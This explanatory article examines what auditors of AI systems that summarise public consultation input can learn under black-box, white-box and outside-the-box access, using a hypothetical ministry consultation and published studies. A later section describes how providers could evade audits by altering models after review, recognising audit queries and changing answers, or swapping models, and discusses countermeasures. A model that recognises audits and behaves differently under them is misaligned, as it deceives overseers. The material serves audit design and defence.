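# Black-box and white-box access for auditors of AI models that synthesise public input

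## What these models do and what an auditor may be allowed to see

A public-input synthesis model is an AI system that turns many people's statements into a summary, a set of statements or predicted preferences. Governments and researchers use such systems when a consultation brings in more text than staff can read. *Traceable by Design* (2026), for example, describes a system in which language models (programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word) extract evidence from the 4,325 responses to the European Union's consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act. Officials may act on such output without reading most of the responses, so outsiders have good reason to check it.

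How much an outside auditor can find out depends on what the developer and the consulting body let them see. Some auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, while others can examine the numbers inside the model, or the instructions and code around it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that queries alone give an auditor too little information. Few researchers have tested that claim on public-input models, so much of the evidence comes from related systems: voting platforms, comment-sorting tools and simulated citizens.

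### One consultation, from submissions to result

In a hypothetical case, a ministry proposes that every AI chatbot must interrupt its user every thirty minutes with a reminder that no human is on the other end. The ministry opens a web form where people rate five statements it has prepared, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and write a paragraph in their own words. The form receives 2,150 submissions. A filter discards 150 as spam, duplicates or off-topic remarks, leaving 2,000.

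A language model sorts the paragraphs by themes such as child safety, annoyance and cost to small firms. One blind participant has written that a pop-up would interrupt her screen reader, the software that reads the page aloud. The model then drafts forty new statements, including "Show the reminder once, at the start, and let users switch off the rest," which nobody had submitted. Another component, the preference predictor, estimates how each of the 2,000 people would rate each draft, producing 80,000 estimated ratings. A selection rule uses these estimates to pick a slate, a short list of five drafts that together should suit as many people as possible. An official tidies the wording, and the ministry publishes the slate with a one-page summary.

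The pipeline is the whole chain from the web form to the published page. Real pipelines vary. Many summarising tools have no preference predictor, and some systems group people by their votes before any model generates text.

### Summarising and predicting

A model can summarise what people said or predict what they would say about something they have not seen. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction between two kinds of query that a pipeline can send to a language model. A generative query asks for a new statement that a given set of people would rate highly, while a discriminative query asks how a given person would rate a given statement.

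Anyone who holds the submissions can check a summary against them, for example by looking for the screen-reader objection in the summary. This takes patience, and readers will disagree about emphasis, but they can all consult the same text.

Suppose the predictor puts the blind participant's rating of the switch-off draft at 4. No document contains her real rating, because nobody asked her. Her paragraph makes 4 plausible, but it also makes 2 plausible if she objects to all pop-ups. To check the estimate, an auditor has to ask her or use held-out judgments, which are ratings she gave earlier that the developer kept away from the model. Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, treat access to real outcomes as a separate step on their seven-step scale, because an auditor who can run a model on real inputs but has no real outcomes to compare will struggle to judge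 its performance. Even held-out judgments don't fully test the predictor if they all concern the ministry's own five statements, since machine-written drafts may differ in kind.

Predicting how people will rate a summary of their opinions is hard. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a study in which 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a machine-written summary on four qualities, such as how well it represented that opinion. When general-purpose language models were given the same opinion and summary, their ratings never correlated with the real ones above 0.4 (1 would be perfect agreement in pattern, 0 none). A small model that the researchers trained on 3,600 of the judgments reached about 0.48 on held-out ones. Inconsistent raters may explain part of the shortfall, since nobody measured how reliably people would repeat their own scores, and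 newer models may do better. The trained model looked stronger when ranking five summarising systems, where its order correlated at 0.70 with the human order. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, so a predictor may be good enough to rank summaries and still misjudge how a particular person, such as a woman who uses a screen reader, would rate one.

### Where each stage can go wrong

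Problems can arise while input is being collected, before any model runs. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 consultations on Polis, an open-source platform where participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements and add their own. Polis groups voters statistically and doesn't need a language model, but its organisers collect, filter and edit input much as the invented ministry does. Organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before a consultation opened. Participants disagreed in 29.4% of their votes on these statements, against 17.0% on statements from other participants, so the choice of opening statements affects how divided a public looks. The platform also determines which statements people see. Under its intended formula, a statement whose only votes are ten agreements gets 121 times the weight of one whose only votes are ten disagreements, other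 things being equal.

Filtering can remove a whole point of view. Polis organisers rejected 45 to 48% of submitted statements, depending on the type of consultation, but a few large consultations raised those overall rates; the median rates were 14 and 30%. Rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes got more passes than comparable ones, but not clearly more disagreement. This pattern fits organisers removing confusing or irrelevant statements better than it fits them censoring unpopular ones, though the votes don't cover statements that organisers rejected before anyone could vote on them.

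Two competent models can group the same public input quite differently. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran four language models on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on what shops must stock if they accept federal food benefits. All four separated support from opposition with about 93 to 96% accuracy on a hand-labelled sample, but the average number of themes they produced ranged from 137 to 237. Some of the extra themes may be synonyms. Giving the models a fixed list of 17 expert categories removed the deepest disagreements, though Najera and colleagues think this suppressed them rather than resolved them. Statistical grouping can also give inconsistent results. When Gelauff recomputed the number of opinion groups from the final votes in 112 consultations, the result matched the platform's reported number in only 70.

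A preference predictor can rely on a stereotype of someone's group. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave a language model 640 profiles of invented Koreans, matched by sex, age, education and region, and asked it eight policy questions from national surveys. Its answers missed the real survey shares by 29 percentage points on average. When the researchers used the original questionnaires, two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region picked the identical pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents. The profiles described each person but did not include their opinion on the topic, so the result applies only partly to a pipeline that starts from what people wrote.

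Text generation tends to lose rare opinions. Across the 18 summarising models in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, people who believed they held a minority view got lower scores for how well the summary represented them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for a question on tariffs and was about 0.02 for one on how AI changes lives. The differences are small, and the scores came from the trained model, not from the people concerned. But the gap between randomly drawn groups was only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

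A rule that picks the drafts with the highest predicted ratings favours drafts that the predictor happens to overrate, so the winning slate's predicted ratings will usually be higher than the ratings participants give it. The choice of rule is also a choice about fairness, because a rule that maximises the average rating can fill all five places with variations on the majority view.

Human editing comes last and may leave no trace. An official can alter the result by changing "let users switch off the rest" to "consider user preferences". Polis organisers cannot edit a statement, so they have to reject it and post a new version, and the exported data does not link the two. Gelauff found that 9.8% of the statements organisers added midway nearly duplicated a statement a participant had submitted earlier, while 0.2% resembled one submitted later. Rewording is the likely reason, but an auditor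 cannot confirm any single case from the data.

### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues supply the vocabulary for what auditors may see, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still uses its main categories.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of output words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) and compute gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would change the output. De facto white-box access permits all of these analyses but does not let the auditor copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers development and deployment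 material: data, prompts, code, documentation and internal test results.

| Access | What it exposes in the chatbot consultation | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The summary, slate or predicted ratings that come back when the auditor sends in test submissions | The reasons for an output, and the stage that shaped it |
| Grey-box | Also, for instance, how the predictor spread its probability over ratings 1 to 5: a "4" at 35% is a different thing from a "4" at 95% | Most of the model's internals |
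| De facto white-box | Activations and gradients of the predictor and the drafting model, and their behaviour after further training, all through a controlled interface | A copy of the weights; the material around the model |
| White-box | The same, with the weights in the auditor's hands | The material around the model |
| Outside-the-box | Original submissions, filter rules, prompts, fine-tuning data, selection code, unedited drafts, logs | How the model would respond to new inputs |

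As *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, black-, grey- and white-box access are cumulative, while outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor can have all of the weights and none of the prompts, or the reverse. In public consultations, different organisations may hold the model and the records of how it was used. A ministry that rents a commercial language model has the submissions, prompts and edits, but may have only black-box access to the model. An auditor would then need permission from both the ministry and the model's provider.

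An auditor who can see just the published submissions and summary has only a small part of the outside-the-box material. They lack even black-box access, because they cannot run test inputs through the model.

Papers use the terms for levels of access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to logs, prompts and configuration but not the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would count most of this as outside-the-box access, so readers learn little from an audit report that describes access only as "grey-box". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to a model from information about it. It also considers the time allowed, since an auditor with a few days cannot design, debug and repeat tests as one with a month can.

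### The questions an audit may have to answer

An auditor needs a claim more definite than "the model is fair", a list of the components in scope and a standard for deciding whether the evidence supports the claim. Claims about a model that synthesises public input fall under six questions.

- Do the predictions match real people? Only real judgments can settle this. Jang and colleagues also built simulated citizens from the records of 498 actual respondents to a 2017 Korean poll on two nuclear reactors. Depending on the model, between 29 and 89% of those taking a side favoured resuming construction; the real figure was 57%. The models had five facts about each respondent, such as age and party, so a predictor with a full paragraph of opinion might do better.

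- Are the predictions equally accurate for all groups? Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of 1,800 sighted participants and 50% of 200 blind ones. Overall accuracy is 86%, which looks respectable. In the Korean survey comparison, the simulated citizens got the direction of a difference between two groups right in 49 of 110 cases and reversed it in 51. An auditor also has to decide which groups count. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the people who thought their opinion was unusual and the people whose text a program flagged as unusual were almost entirely different people.

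- Does the result represent the participants? Perfect predictions would not guarantee it, since the selection rule might ignore a large minority. Nor does a slate that represents the participants necessarily represent the country, if the web form mostly reached people who already dislike chatbots.

- Does the model have a slant, meaning a lean towards one position whatever people submit? An auditor can send in two mirror-image sets of submissions and compare the summaries. Simulated debates give some reason to worry. Jang and colleagues had groups of six simulated citizens argue for three rounds, and on six of seven questions the groups finished near the same split whether they had begun all in favour, all against or evenly divided.

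- Which stage caused a fault? If the screen-reader objection is missing from the published page, the filter may have discarded it, the sorting model may have filed it under "annoyance", the drafting model may have skipped it, the selection rule may have passed over it, or the official may have cut it. The page looks the same in each case. Intermediate records can tell these apart. So can tests of each component, which an auditor who can query only the whole system cannot run.

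- Is the audited system the one that the ministry used? *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a company selling access to a language model could secretly substitute a cheaper one, and could even recognise test queries and treat them differently. *API-TAIL* (2026) covers auditors who hold the advertised model's weights: they can run it themselves and compare its word probabilities with the text that the service returns. A company that swaps only a small share of replies is the hard case, and legitimate differences in set-up can look like a swap. Honest parties can cause a mismatch too. A programming error made Polis show statements in roughly uniform random order from March 2025 to July 2026, so an auditor who relied on the intended formula would have described a system that nobody was running.

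## Whether queries are enough: the main arguments

Two papers from 2024 set out most of the argument over whether queries can answer such questions. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for an auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that queries are the only form of access every audit needs, and that any further access should depend on what the auditor is trying to show.

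Both papers argue from general principles and other people's findings, and neither is about public input. Many of the findings Casper and colleagues collect concern image classifiers or attempts to make chatbots misbehave. Cen and Alur take their running example from a New York City law on hiring software. A preference predictor does a much narrower job than a chatbot, which makes some objections to relying on queries much weaker and others stronger.

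### What queries miss

An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that such guesses tend to miss rare failures, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that switches the model to different behaviour. This objection is weak for a consultation that has already closed, because an auditor who has the invented ministry's submissions and the right version of the model can rerun all 80,000 estimated ratings. But the objection applies fully if the ministry wants a certificate for its next consultation, because people will write about something else and a campaign group may work out which phrases push its favourite draft up the ranking.

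Casper and colleagues also object that outsiders cannot study a system's parts separately. How much this matters depends on which parts the auditor can query. An auditor who can query the predictor directly is already studying a part, without access to its weights. An auditor who can query only the whole pipeline can miss the predictor's errors. Suppose the predictor gives the blind participant a 4 for the switch-off draft when she would have given it a 2. In an average over 2,000 people, that error changes the result by a thousandth of a point, and the selection rule will almost certainly pick the same slate either way. The auditor could submit many altered versions of her paragraph and never see the error. A separate query interface for each component, or logs of the intermediate results, would therefore answer the objection without the much bigger concession of white-box access.

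The auditor's choice of questions also affects the results. Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of the people who wrote a long paragraph and 60% of those who wrote one line. If 80% of the auditor's test set is long paragraphs, the auditor will report 84% accuracy. If 70% of real submissions are only one line, the true figure is 69%. The auditor can fix this by drawing test cases at random from the real submissions, but only if the ministry provides them.

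An audit that uses random drawing can still miss bias. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still have biased reasoning. A predictor might put blind participants a point too low on drafts about accessibility and a point too high on drafts about cost. These errors cancel out when averaged over all drafts, so the auditor will find the bias only by thinking to split the results by topic.

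Casper and colleagues' strongest argument concerns explanations. Methods that vary the input and watch the output often fail to identify what caused a decision. Asking a language model to justify its answer is no better, since the justification tends not to match the process that produced the answer. An auditor who is checking only a claim about accuracy does not need explanations and can simply compare the predicted ratings with the real ones.

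The blind participant might complain that the predictor treated her as a typical blind person and ignored what she wrote. An auditor cannot settle this by removing the signs of her disability from the paragraph and checking whether the predicted rating changes. Her objection is that the pop-up interrupts her screen reader, so any edit that removes the disability also alters the objection. If the rating changes, the auditor cannot tell which of the two caused it.

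Queries also give little guidance on how to repair a model. The main remedy they allow is training the model on the examples it got wrong, which can leave the underlying fault in place. That limitation is acceptable for an auditor who only has to report findings, but not for the ministry, which has to fix the predictor.

### What internals and development records would add

With gradients, an auditor can search systematically for the smallest change to a submission that shifts its predicted rating, which works better than trying edits by hand. The technique works best on images, because a pixel can be made slightly darker. Text can only be changed in whole units, so the search is harder, and Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods compete well with gradient-based search on language models. An auditor of a predictor would mainly use the technique to find out how easily a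 campaign could game the ranking.

Access to activations allows a different kind of test. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries can only provide examples. If a classifier trained on the model's activations cannot distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the auditor has better evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to their politics. That evidence is still limited, because a different classifier might succeed.

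The same test could be used to examine the complaint about stereotyping, but the result would probably be inconclusive. A paragraph about a screen reader is bound to leave some trace of blindness in the activations, but the trace doesn't show that the predictor used it. Later experiments have tested how much such methods find and where their results are misleading.

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a developer's safety training has suppressed, such as giving instructions for a crime. A predictor that returns a number from 1 to 5 has few such abilities, so it would be more sensible for auditors to look for a hidden bias towards one side of a debate.

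Development records look more useful for this sort of model. Casper and colleagues observe that a system trained on judgments from an unrepresentative group may absorb that group's biases. If the records show that the developer's raters were mostly young city-dwellers with good eyesight, the auditor knows before sending any queries to check how the model treats input from older, rural or visually impaired people. The developer's own test results also help, because the auditor can focus on what the developer didn't test.

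For a predictor, the most important record may be the list of judgments the developer used for training. A score on held-out judgments is informative only if the developer kept them out of training. A predictor trained on the blind participant's five ratings may reproduce them perfectly but fail to predict how she would rate a sixth statement. Auditors cannot reliably distinguish recall from prediction through queries, and access to the weights may not be enough either. A complete training list would settle the question by showing which judgments were used.

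### Why Cen and Alur start with queries

Cen and Alur ask what each kind of access can establish about the system people will use. Training data can point to problems, such as a group that barely appears in it. But developers can train many different models on the same data, depending on the settings and the random numbers the training starts from. Two predictors trained on identical ratings might both be right 80% of the time and still make different predictions about the blind participant.

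Knowing the training procedure helps, and might have helped a lot in a case Cen and Alur describe. Around 2017, one part of Facebook's feed-ranking algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Someone who saw that weighting early could have asked for a justification, but could not have told from it exactly what the finished system would promote. Knowing a model's architecture, meaning its layout without its weights, is similarly useful but limited. When the social network X published the layout of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that about half of the posts shown to a user come from accounts they don't follow, but could not work out what any particular user would see.

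Only the trained model avoids this problem, and queries are the least intrusive way to examine it because they reveal no code or training data. An auditor can try cases that haven't come up yet, and can reuse the same test when the developer changes the model's design. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car. Having the weights is like also being able to inspect every part of the car, but the crash test shows directly what happens in a crash.

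Their reasoning also applies to prompts, which they don't discuss at length. If a ministry publishes the instruction "represent minority views fairly", readers learn what the ministry wanted, but only running the model with that instruction shows what it does with a minority view. Auditors therefore have to query the model as the ministry configured it, since the same commercial model in an ordinary chat window is a different system.

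The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries are not enough in every context because they cannot reveal a developer's intentions, show whether it followed good practice or give an injured person everything needed for a legal claim. They also cite Casper and colleagues to say that internal access can reveal more about how to correct a fault. Casper and colleagues call queries useful, and every white-box audit they describe includes the ability to run the model.

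Cen and Alur think that access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, and that it exposes trade secrets and makes audits hard to standardise. Casper and colleagues worry more about auditors accepting too little access. They think a weak audit can do harm by creating unearned trust in the system, and that query-only audits may become the norm if regulators get used to them. Standards that rely on an auditor's intuition won't settle the matter for a preference predictor. Cen and Alur propose requiring the auditor to write down exactly what would count as evidence.

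### An audit as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test is the standard statistical procedure for deciding whether data contradict an assumption. The auditor states a measurable requirement, for example that the predictor should be equally accurate for blind and sighted participants. The auditor then adopts a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and keeps it unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The auditor must also set an acceptable rate of false alarms and state assumptions about where the test cases come from. If query results cannot support the test, the auditor should ask for the further access that would supply what is missing.

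The presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that the predictor complies, the ministry benefits from handing over as little data as possible, because a test on little data rarely rejects the presumption. Cen and Alur find this weakness in New York City's Local Law 144, whose rules call for enough data to make a bias audit "statistically significant" without specifying the presumption. A statistically significant result can only count against a presumption of compliance, so under that presumption a fair system cannot meet the requirement.

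An auditor can instead presume that the predictor is at least ten percentage points less accurate for blind participants and leave the ministry to disprove it, which gives the ministry a reason to want more data. If the true accuracy is 80% for both groups, the ministry would need about 250 judgments from each group to have a four-in-five chance of succeeding. This assumes the auditor accepts a 2.5% risk of wrongly clearing a predictor whose accuracy gap is exactly ten points.

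To see what the ordinary version costs, suppose the predictor is right about 80% of sighted participants and 70% of blind ones. "Right" here means correctly predicting whether the person would rate a draft 4 or higher. The auditor presumes equal accuracy, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction (5% two-sided significance) and wants an 80% chance of noticing the gap (80% power). For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number of judgments in each is:

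n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power, and 0.75 is the average accuracy. The two terms in the square brackets come to about 1.20 and 0.51. The square of their sum is 2.93, and dividing that by 0.01 gives about 293 independent judgments per group.

If blind people make up a tenth of the panel and each person gives one judgment, collecting 293 judgments from blind participants takes a panel of about 2,930. Such a panel also includes 2,637 sighted people, and using all their judgments makes the estimate for the sighted group more precise, so the test needs fewer than 2,930 people. Recruiting extra blind participants reduces the required panel size much further.

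| How the auditor builds the panel | Blind | Sighted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits equal numbers from each group | 293 | 293 | 586 |
| Recruits in proportion until 293 blind people have joined | 293 | 2,637 | 2,930 |
| Recruits in proportion and relies on the larger sighted group | 155 | 1,395 | 1,550 |

If all 200 blind and 1,800 sighted participants in the invented consultation rated a single machine-written draft, the auditor would have about an 88% chance of detecting the gap. But many people don't answer follow-up surveys. If a fifth of each group replied, the chance would drop to about 33%, and a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that there is no gap. Detecting a smaller gap also takes many more judgments. Telling 80% from 75%, for example, takes about 1,094 in each of two equal groups.

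Asking each person for several ratings helps less than it seems to, because a predictor that is wrong about someone once is likely to be wrong about them again. If the correlation between errors about the same person is 0.2, five ratings from one person are worth about 2.8 independent ones. Testing many groups creates a different problem, which Cen and Alur call multiple testing. An auditor who runs 20 independent comparisons on a perfectly even-handed predictor, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

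All of these numbers are counts of human judgments, either held out earlier or newly collected. Queries return only predictions, however many the auditor sends. White-box access doesn't change this, because the blind participant's real opinion of the switch-off draft isn't in the weights either. For accuracy, then, the argument between the two papers matters less than whether anyone has collected real ratings from enough people in the smaller groups.

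### When the developer can anticipate the questions

The argument so far assumes that the developer answers the auditor exactly as it answers everyone else. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, although they list manipulation among the problems still to solve. That claim is too strong. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found, so the regulators were searching a library that Meta had already cleaned.

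Most of the theorems use demographic parity, the share of one group that gets a positive answer minus the share of the other. For a predictor, that could be the share of blind participants it expects to approve of a draft, minus the share of sighted ones. This is a bad standard for public input, because blind and sighted people may really disagree about pop-ups, and an accurate predictor should then show a gap. But the measure is convenient for theory because it needs no true answers, and the theorems still show what a developer can do undetected when nobody checks its answers against the truth.

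#### Changing the model after the audit

One possibility is that the developer behaves well during the audit and changes the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, analyse this case under the following assumptions:

- There is a finite set of possible inputs, each answer is yes or no, and everyone knows which of two groups each input belongs to.
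- The auditor knows what general type of model the developer uses.
- The developer's new model must repeat the old answers on every input the auditor tried, since the auditor could check those again. Elsewhere it is free.
- For Theorem 1, the type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers at all.

Under these assumptions, the parity gap after the change can lie anywhere in a range whose width is 2 minus the sum of the two groups' audited shares. That width depends only on how many people the auditor covers in each group, so no method of choosing individuals can do better than choosing them at random in the right proportions.

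An auditor with 200 queries for one draft in the chatbot consultation could spread them evenly, covering a tenth of the blind participants and a tenth of the sighted ones, which leaves a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2. Using all 200 on the blind participants narrows it to 1. Both results are poor, but the consultation has only 2,000 participants, and querying them all brings the range to zero, which isn't an option on the web platforms in the paper. The theorem is still a serious obstacle to certifying the predictor for people who haven't written in yet.

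No real model can produce every possible pattern, so a corollary relaxes that assumption. It covers models that can fit any answers on a limited number of inputs and still predict group membership, or its opposite, with a bounded error rate on the rest. For these models, the paper proves a lower limit on the range, which is looser than the exact formula in Theorem 1. The limit still depends on the group proportions and not on the individuals chosen, and the paper draws the same conclusion from it.

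The paper's experiments used 500 configurations of four fairly simple model types, on tables of data about exams, reoffending and income. More flexible models were harder to audit. The configurations that predicted best were mostly easy to audit, so an honest developer who chose a model for its accuracy would usually pick one that auditors could check. But a dishonest developer could usually switch to the configuration that was hardest to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. The researchers conclude that regulators should get more than black-box access. They didn't test language models, but the flexibility of those models suggests that they would also be hard to audit.

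*Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines how much unfairness a strategic company can always preserve when the auditor has a fixed budget, and *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) examines which types of model remain auditable when their developers update them. Careful query selection can still help an auditor who wants a good estimate from few queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method with this aim for language models that the auditor can only query.

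#### Changing the answers during the audit

A developer that recognises the auditor's questions can change its system's answers during the audit. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study an auditor who checks the answers against a prior expectation of what an honest system would say. They assume the worst case for the auditor, in which the developer receives all the questions at once and knows that they belong to an audit.

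Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that the developer also knows the auditor's reference material, and that at least one set of answers would look both plausible and fair. The developer can then always give such a set and pass. So if the ministry publishes its validation ratings before the audit, those ratings no longer protect anyone from a dishonest developer.

An auditor with secret reference data has a chance of catching a cheating developer. Theorem 4.3 assumes that the auditor holds private labelled examples, that an honest model would fall within a set distance of those labels, and that every model within that distance is equally likely. It also assumes that a cheating developer changes its answers as little as it can while making them look fair. The chance of catching it then depends on how many examples the auditor has, and on how far the labels are from parity compared with the error the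 auditor tolerates. If the true labels already show perfect parity, the chance is zero, because moving towards parity also moves the answers towards the truth.

How much developers could hide depended mainly on how much error was tolerated. In experiments on celebrity photographs and US employment records, they could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. With audits of up to 5,000 examples, the amount they could hide fell to zero on only one task, recognising whether someone was smiling. That task is easy, so a model's genuine answers contain few mistakes and doctored ones stand out.

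Predicting opinions is closer to the opposite extreme. Even the purpose-trained model in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* matched people's real ratings only loosely. At that level of accuracy, an auditor has to tolerate a lot of unintentional error, and deliberate distortion can go undetected within it.

#### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues (2026) calculate the fewest answers a developer must change to hide unfairness from an audit, assuming it knows the questions and can alter any answer. This minimum is the amount of unfairness it has to hide, multiplied by the size of the smaller group in the audit. With 200 people in each group, hiding one percentage point of unfairness takes two altered answers. With 40 blind and 360 sighted people, hiding ten points takes four. Unfairness to small groups is therefore the easiest to hide, and these groups are often the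 people an audit of public input most needs to protect.

The paper's remedy is to hide the audit inside a much larger pool of questions. The developer answers the whole pool and commits to its answers cryptographically. The auditor then looks up a random sample of the answers using private information retrieval, a technique that keeps the developer from learning which ones were looked up. The auditor also includes a few check questions to which the system's ordinary answers are already known. To be confident of passing, the developer has to alter answers across the whole pool, including some extra to allow for chance in the sampling, and any altered answer might be to a check question.

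In calculations on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching a cheat. On hate-speech data where the smaller group was about 8% of the pool, the chance stayed very small even with 50 check questions. The doubling also deserves some caution because the theorem, which assumes a uniformly random sample, shows how many alterations are enough for the developer to pass with a given probability, but not that fewer would fail. If the pool and the sample have the same mix of groups, all of the improvement comes from the extra alterations made as a safety margin, which a developer willing to risk failing might skip.

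For the ministry's predictor, the pool could be all 80,000 pairs of participants and drafts, and the auditor would keep secret which pairs it holds real ratings for. A developer that doesn't know the real ratings cannot raise the predictor's accuracy just by altering answers, but it can lower it. Reversing one in six of the yes-or-no predictions for sighted participants would reduce accuracy for that group from 80% to 70% and close the gap with blind participants. An auditor should therefore report the accuracy for each group as well as the difference. The developer could also swap in a better model for the audit, which the auditor can catch by comparing the new predictions with the ones the ministry stored when it chose the slate.

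This kind of secrecy depends on the auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that earlier work on manipulation treats the company as the adversary and assumes the auditor is honest. It studies what happens when an auditor colludes. If a ministry hires its own auditor and learns from them which participants they plan to contact again, it knows the audit questions in advance.

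## Generative social choice: testing predicted votes against real ones

Generative social choice builds a slate with a mathematical guarantee that it represents the participants fairly. The guarantee holds if a language model answers the generative and discriminative queries perfectly. No model does, so an auditor has to find out how wrong the answers are and whether the errors matter. The researchers who devised the method published their prompts, their survey questions and the participants' full responses, which an auditor can use for this check.

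### How the algorithm builds a slate

Suppose 100 people have written down their views and the slate should have five statements, so that each statement stands for 20 people. The algorithm runs five rounds, each with the same steps:

1. A generative query asks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible. A statement that 20 people would rate 5 beats one that 19 people would rate 6 and everyone else would rate 2.
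2. The algorithm adds this statement to the slate.
3. Discriminative queries estimate how each remaining person would rate it.
4. The algorithm removes the 20 people with the highest estimates, because they now have a statement, and starts the next round with everyone else.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both kinds of query. To predict a rating, they gave the model a person's written answers, ratings of other statements and reasons for those ratings. They then asked it to rate how well a new statement captured the person's view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, rather than using the single number it returned. A prediction split evenly between 4 and 5 became 4.5. The method therefore needs grey-box access just to run. An auditor who receives only the final digit cannot see the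 estimates the algorithm used, but could approximate them by repeating each query many times.

GPT-4o performed poorly on the generative query as the theory defines it. It wrote good compromise statements for a given group, but was poor at identifying which people could agree with each other. The researchers therefore formed candidate groups by statistical clustering, had the model write a statement for each group, and used the predictor to choose the best draft. The predictor is also used to determine who leaves after each round, so the same error can affect both the choice of statement and who leaves.

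### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people, k the number of statements on the slate and u_i(α) person i's real rating of a statement α. A slate has balanced justified representation if it is possible to assign each person i to a statement ω(i) on the slate, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group S, statement α and rating level θ meet all of these conditions:

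- S contains at least n/k people.
- u_i(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S.
- u_i(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S.

The statement α can be any statement, including one that nobody has written. With 100 people and five statements, the guarantee means that no group of 20 people would all rate the same missing statement at least 5, say, while all rating the statements assigned to them below 5.

The equal-sized groups keep the slate proportional. Suppose 80 people want chatbot reminders switched off and 20 want to keep them. If a slate has one statement against reminders and four in favour, everyone likes at least one statement, but the 20 supporters get four of the five. With 20 people per statement, only 20 opponents can be assigned to the one they like, so the other 60 have a valid complaint.

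The algorithm provably delivers this if its generative queries are perfect. If 20 people would all rate some statement at θ or higher, all 20 are still present at the start of the round in which the first of them leaves, so a statement with a 20th-highest rating of at least θ is available. A perfect query must return one whose 20th-highest rating is at least that high. Everyone who leaves in that round therefore rates their statement at θ or higher. This includes at least one of the 20, so the group has no joint complaint.

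Smaller groups get no protection. In the ministry's consultation, with 2,000 participants and five statements, a group needs 400 people to be entitled to a statement, so the 200 blind participants could not claim one on their own. With ten statements, the threshold would be 200. An auditor should therefore ask who chose the number of statements and why.

The shared level θ also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a statement missing from the slate would raise 19 people's ratings from 1 to 5 and a twentieth person's from 5 to 6. All 20 would be better off, but no single level separates their new ratings from their old ones, so the guarantee allows the slate. The researchers chose this weaker rule because a slate that satisfies the stronger one doesn't always exist.

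Representation also depends on how many people each generative query covers. For 100 people and five statements, the researchers prove that no algorithm can guarantee balanced justified representation if each query covers 16 people or fewer, however many queries it sends. The proof relies on contrived patterns of opinion. With more realistic patterns, a random sample is enough, and its size need not grow with the number of participants. An auditor would need the pipeline's code or logs to know how many submissions went into each prompt.

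### The abortion survey

In August 2024 the researchers recruited 100 US residents online, matched to the population by gender and 2020 vote, and asked them about abortion. Each person answered four open questions, summarised their position in three sentences and rated five example statements that GPT-4o had written without seeing anyone's answers. The algorithm produced a slate with three statements in favour of legal abortion, one against it in most cases and one in between.

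A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the slate. The researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement in whatever way gave the highest average rating. In total, 54 people thought their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 thought it did "excellently", which gives the headline figure of 84 out of 100. Only one person gave a rating below "well".

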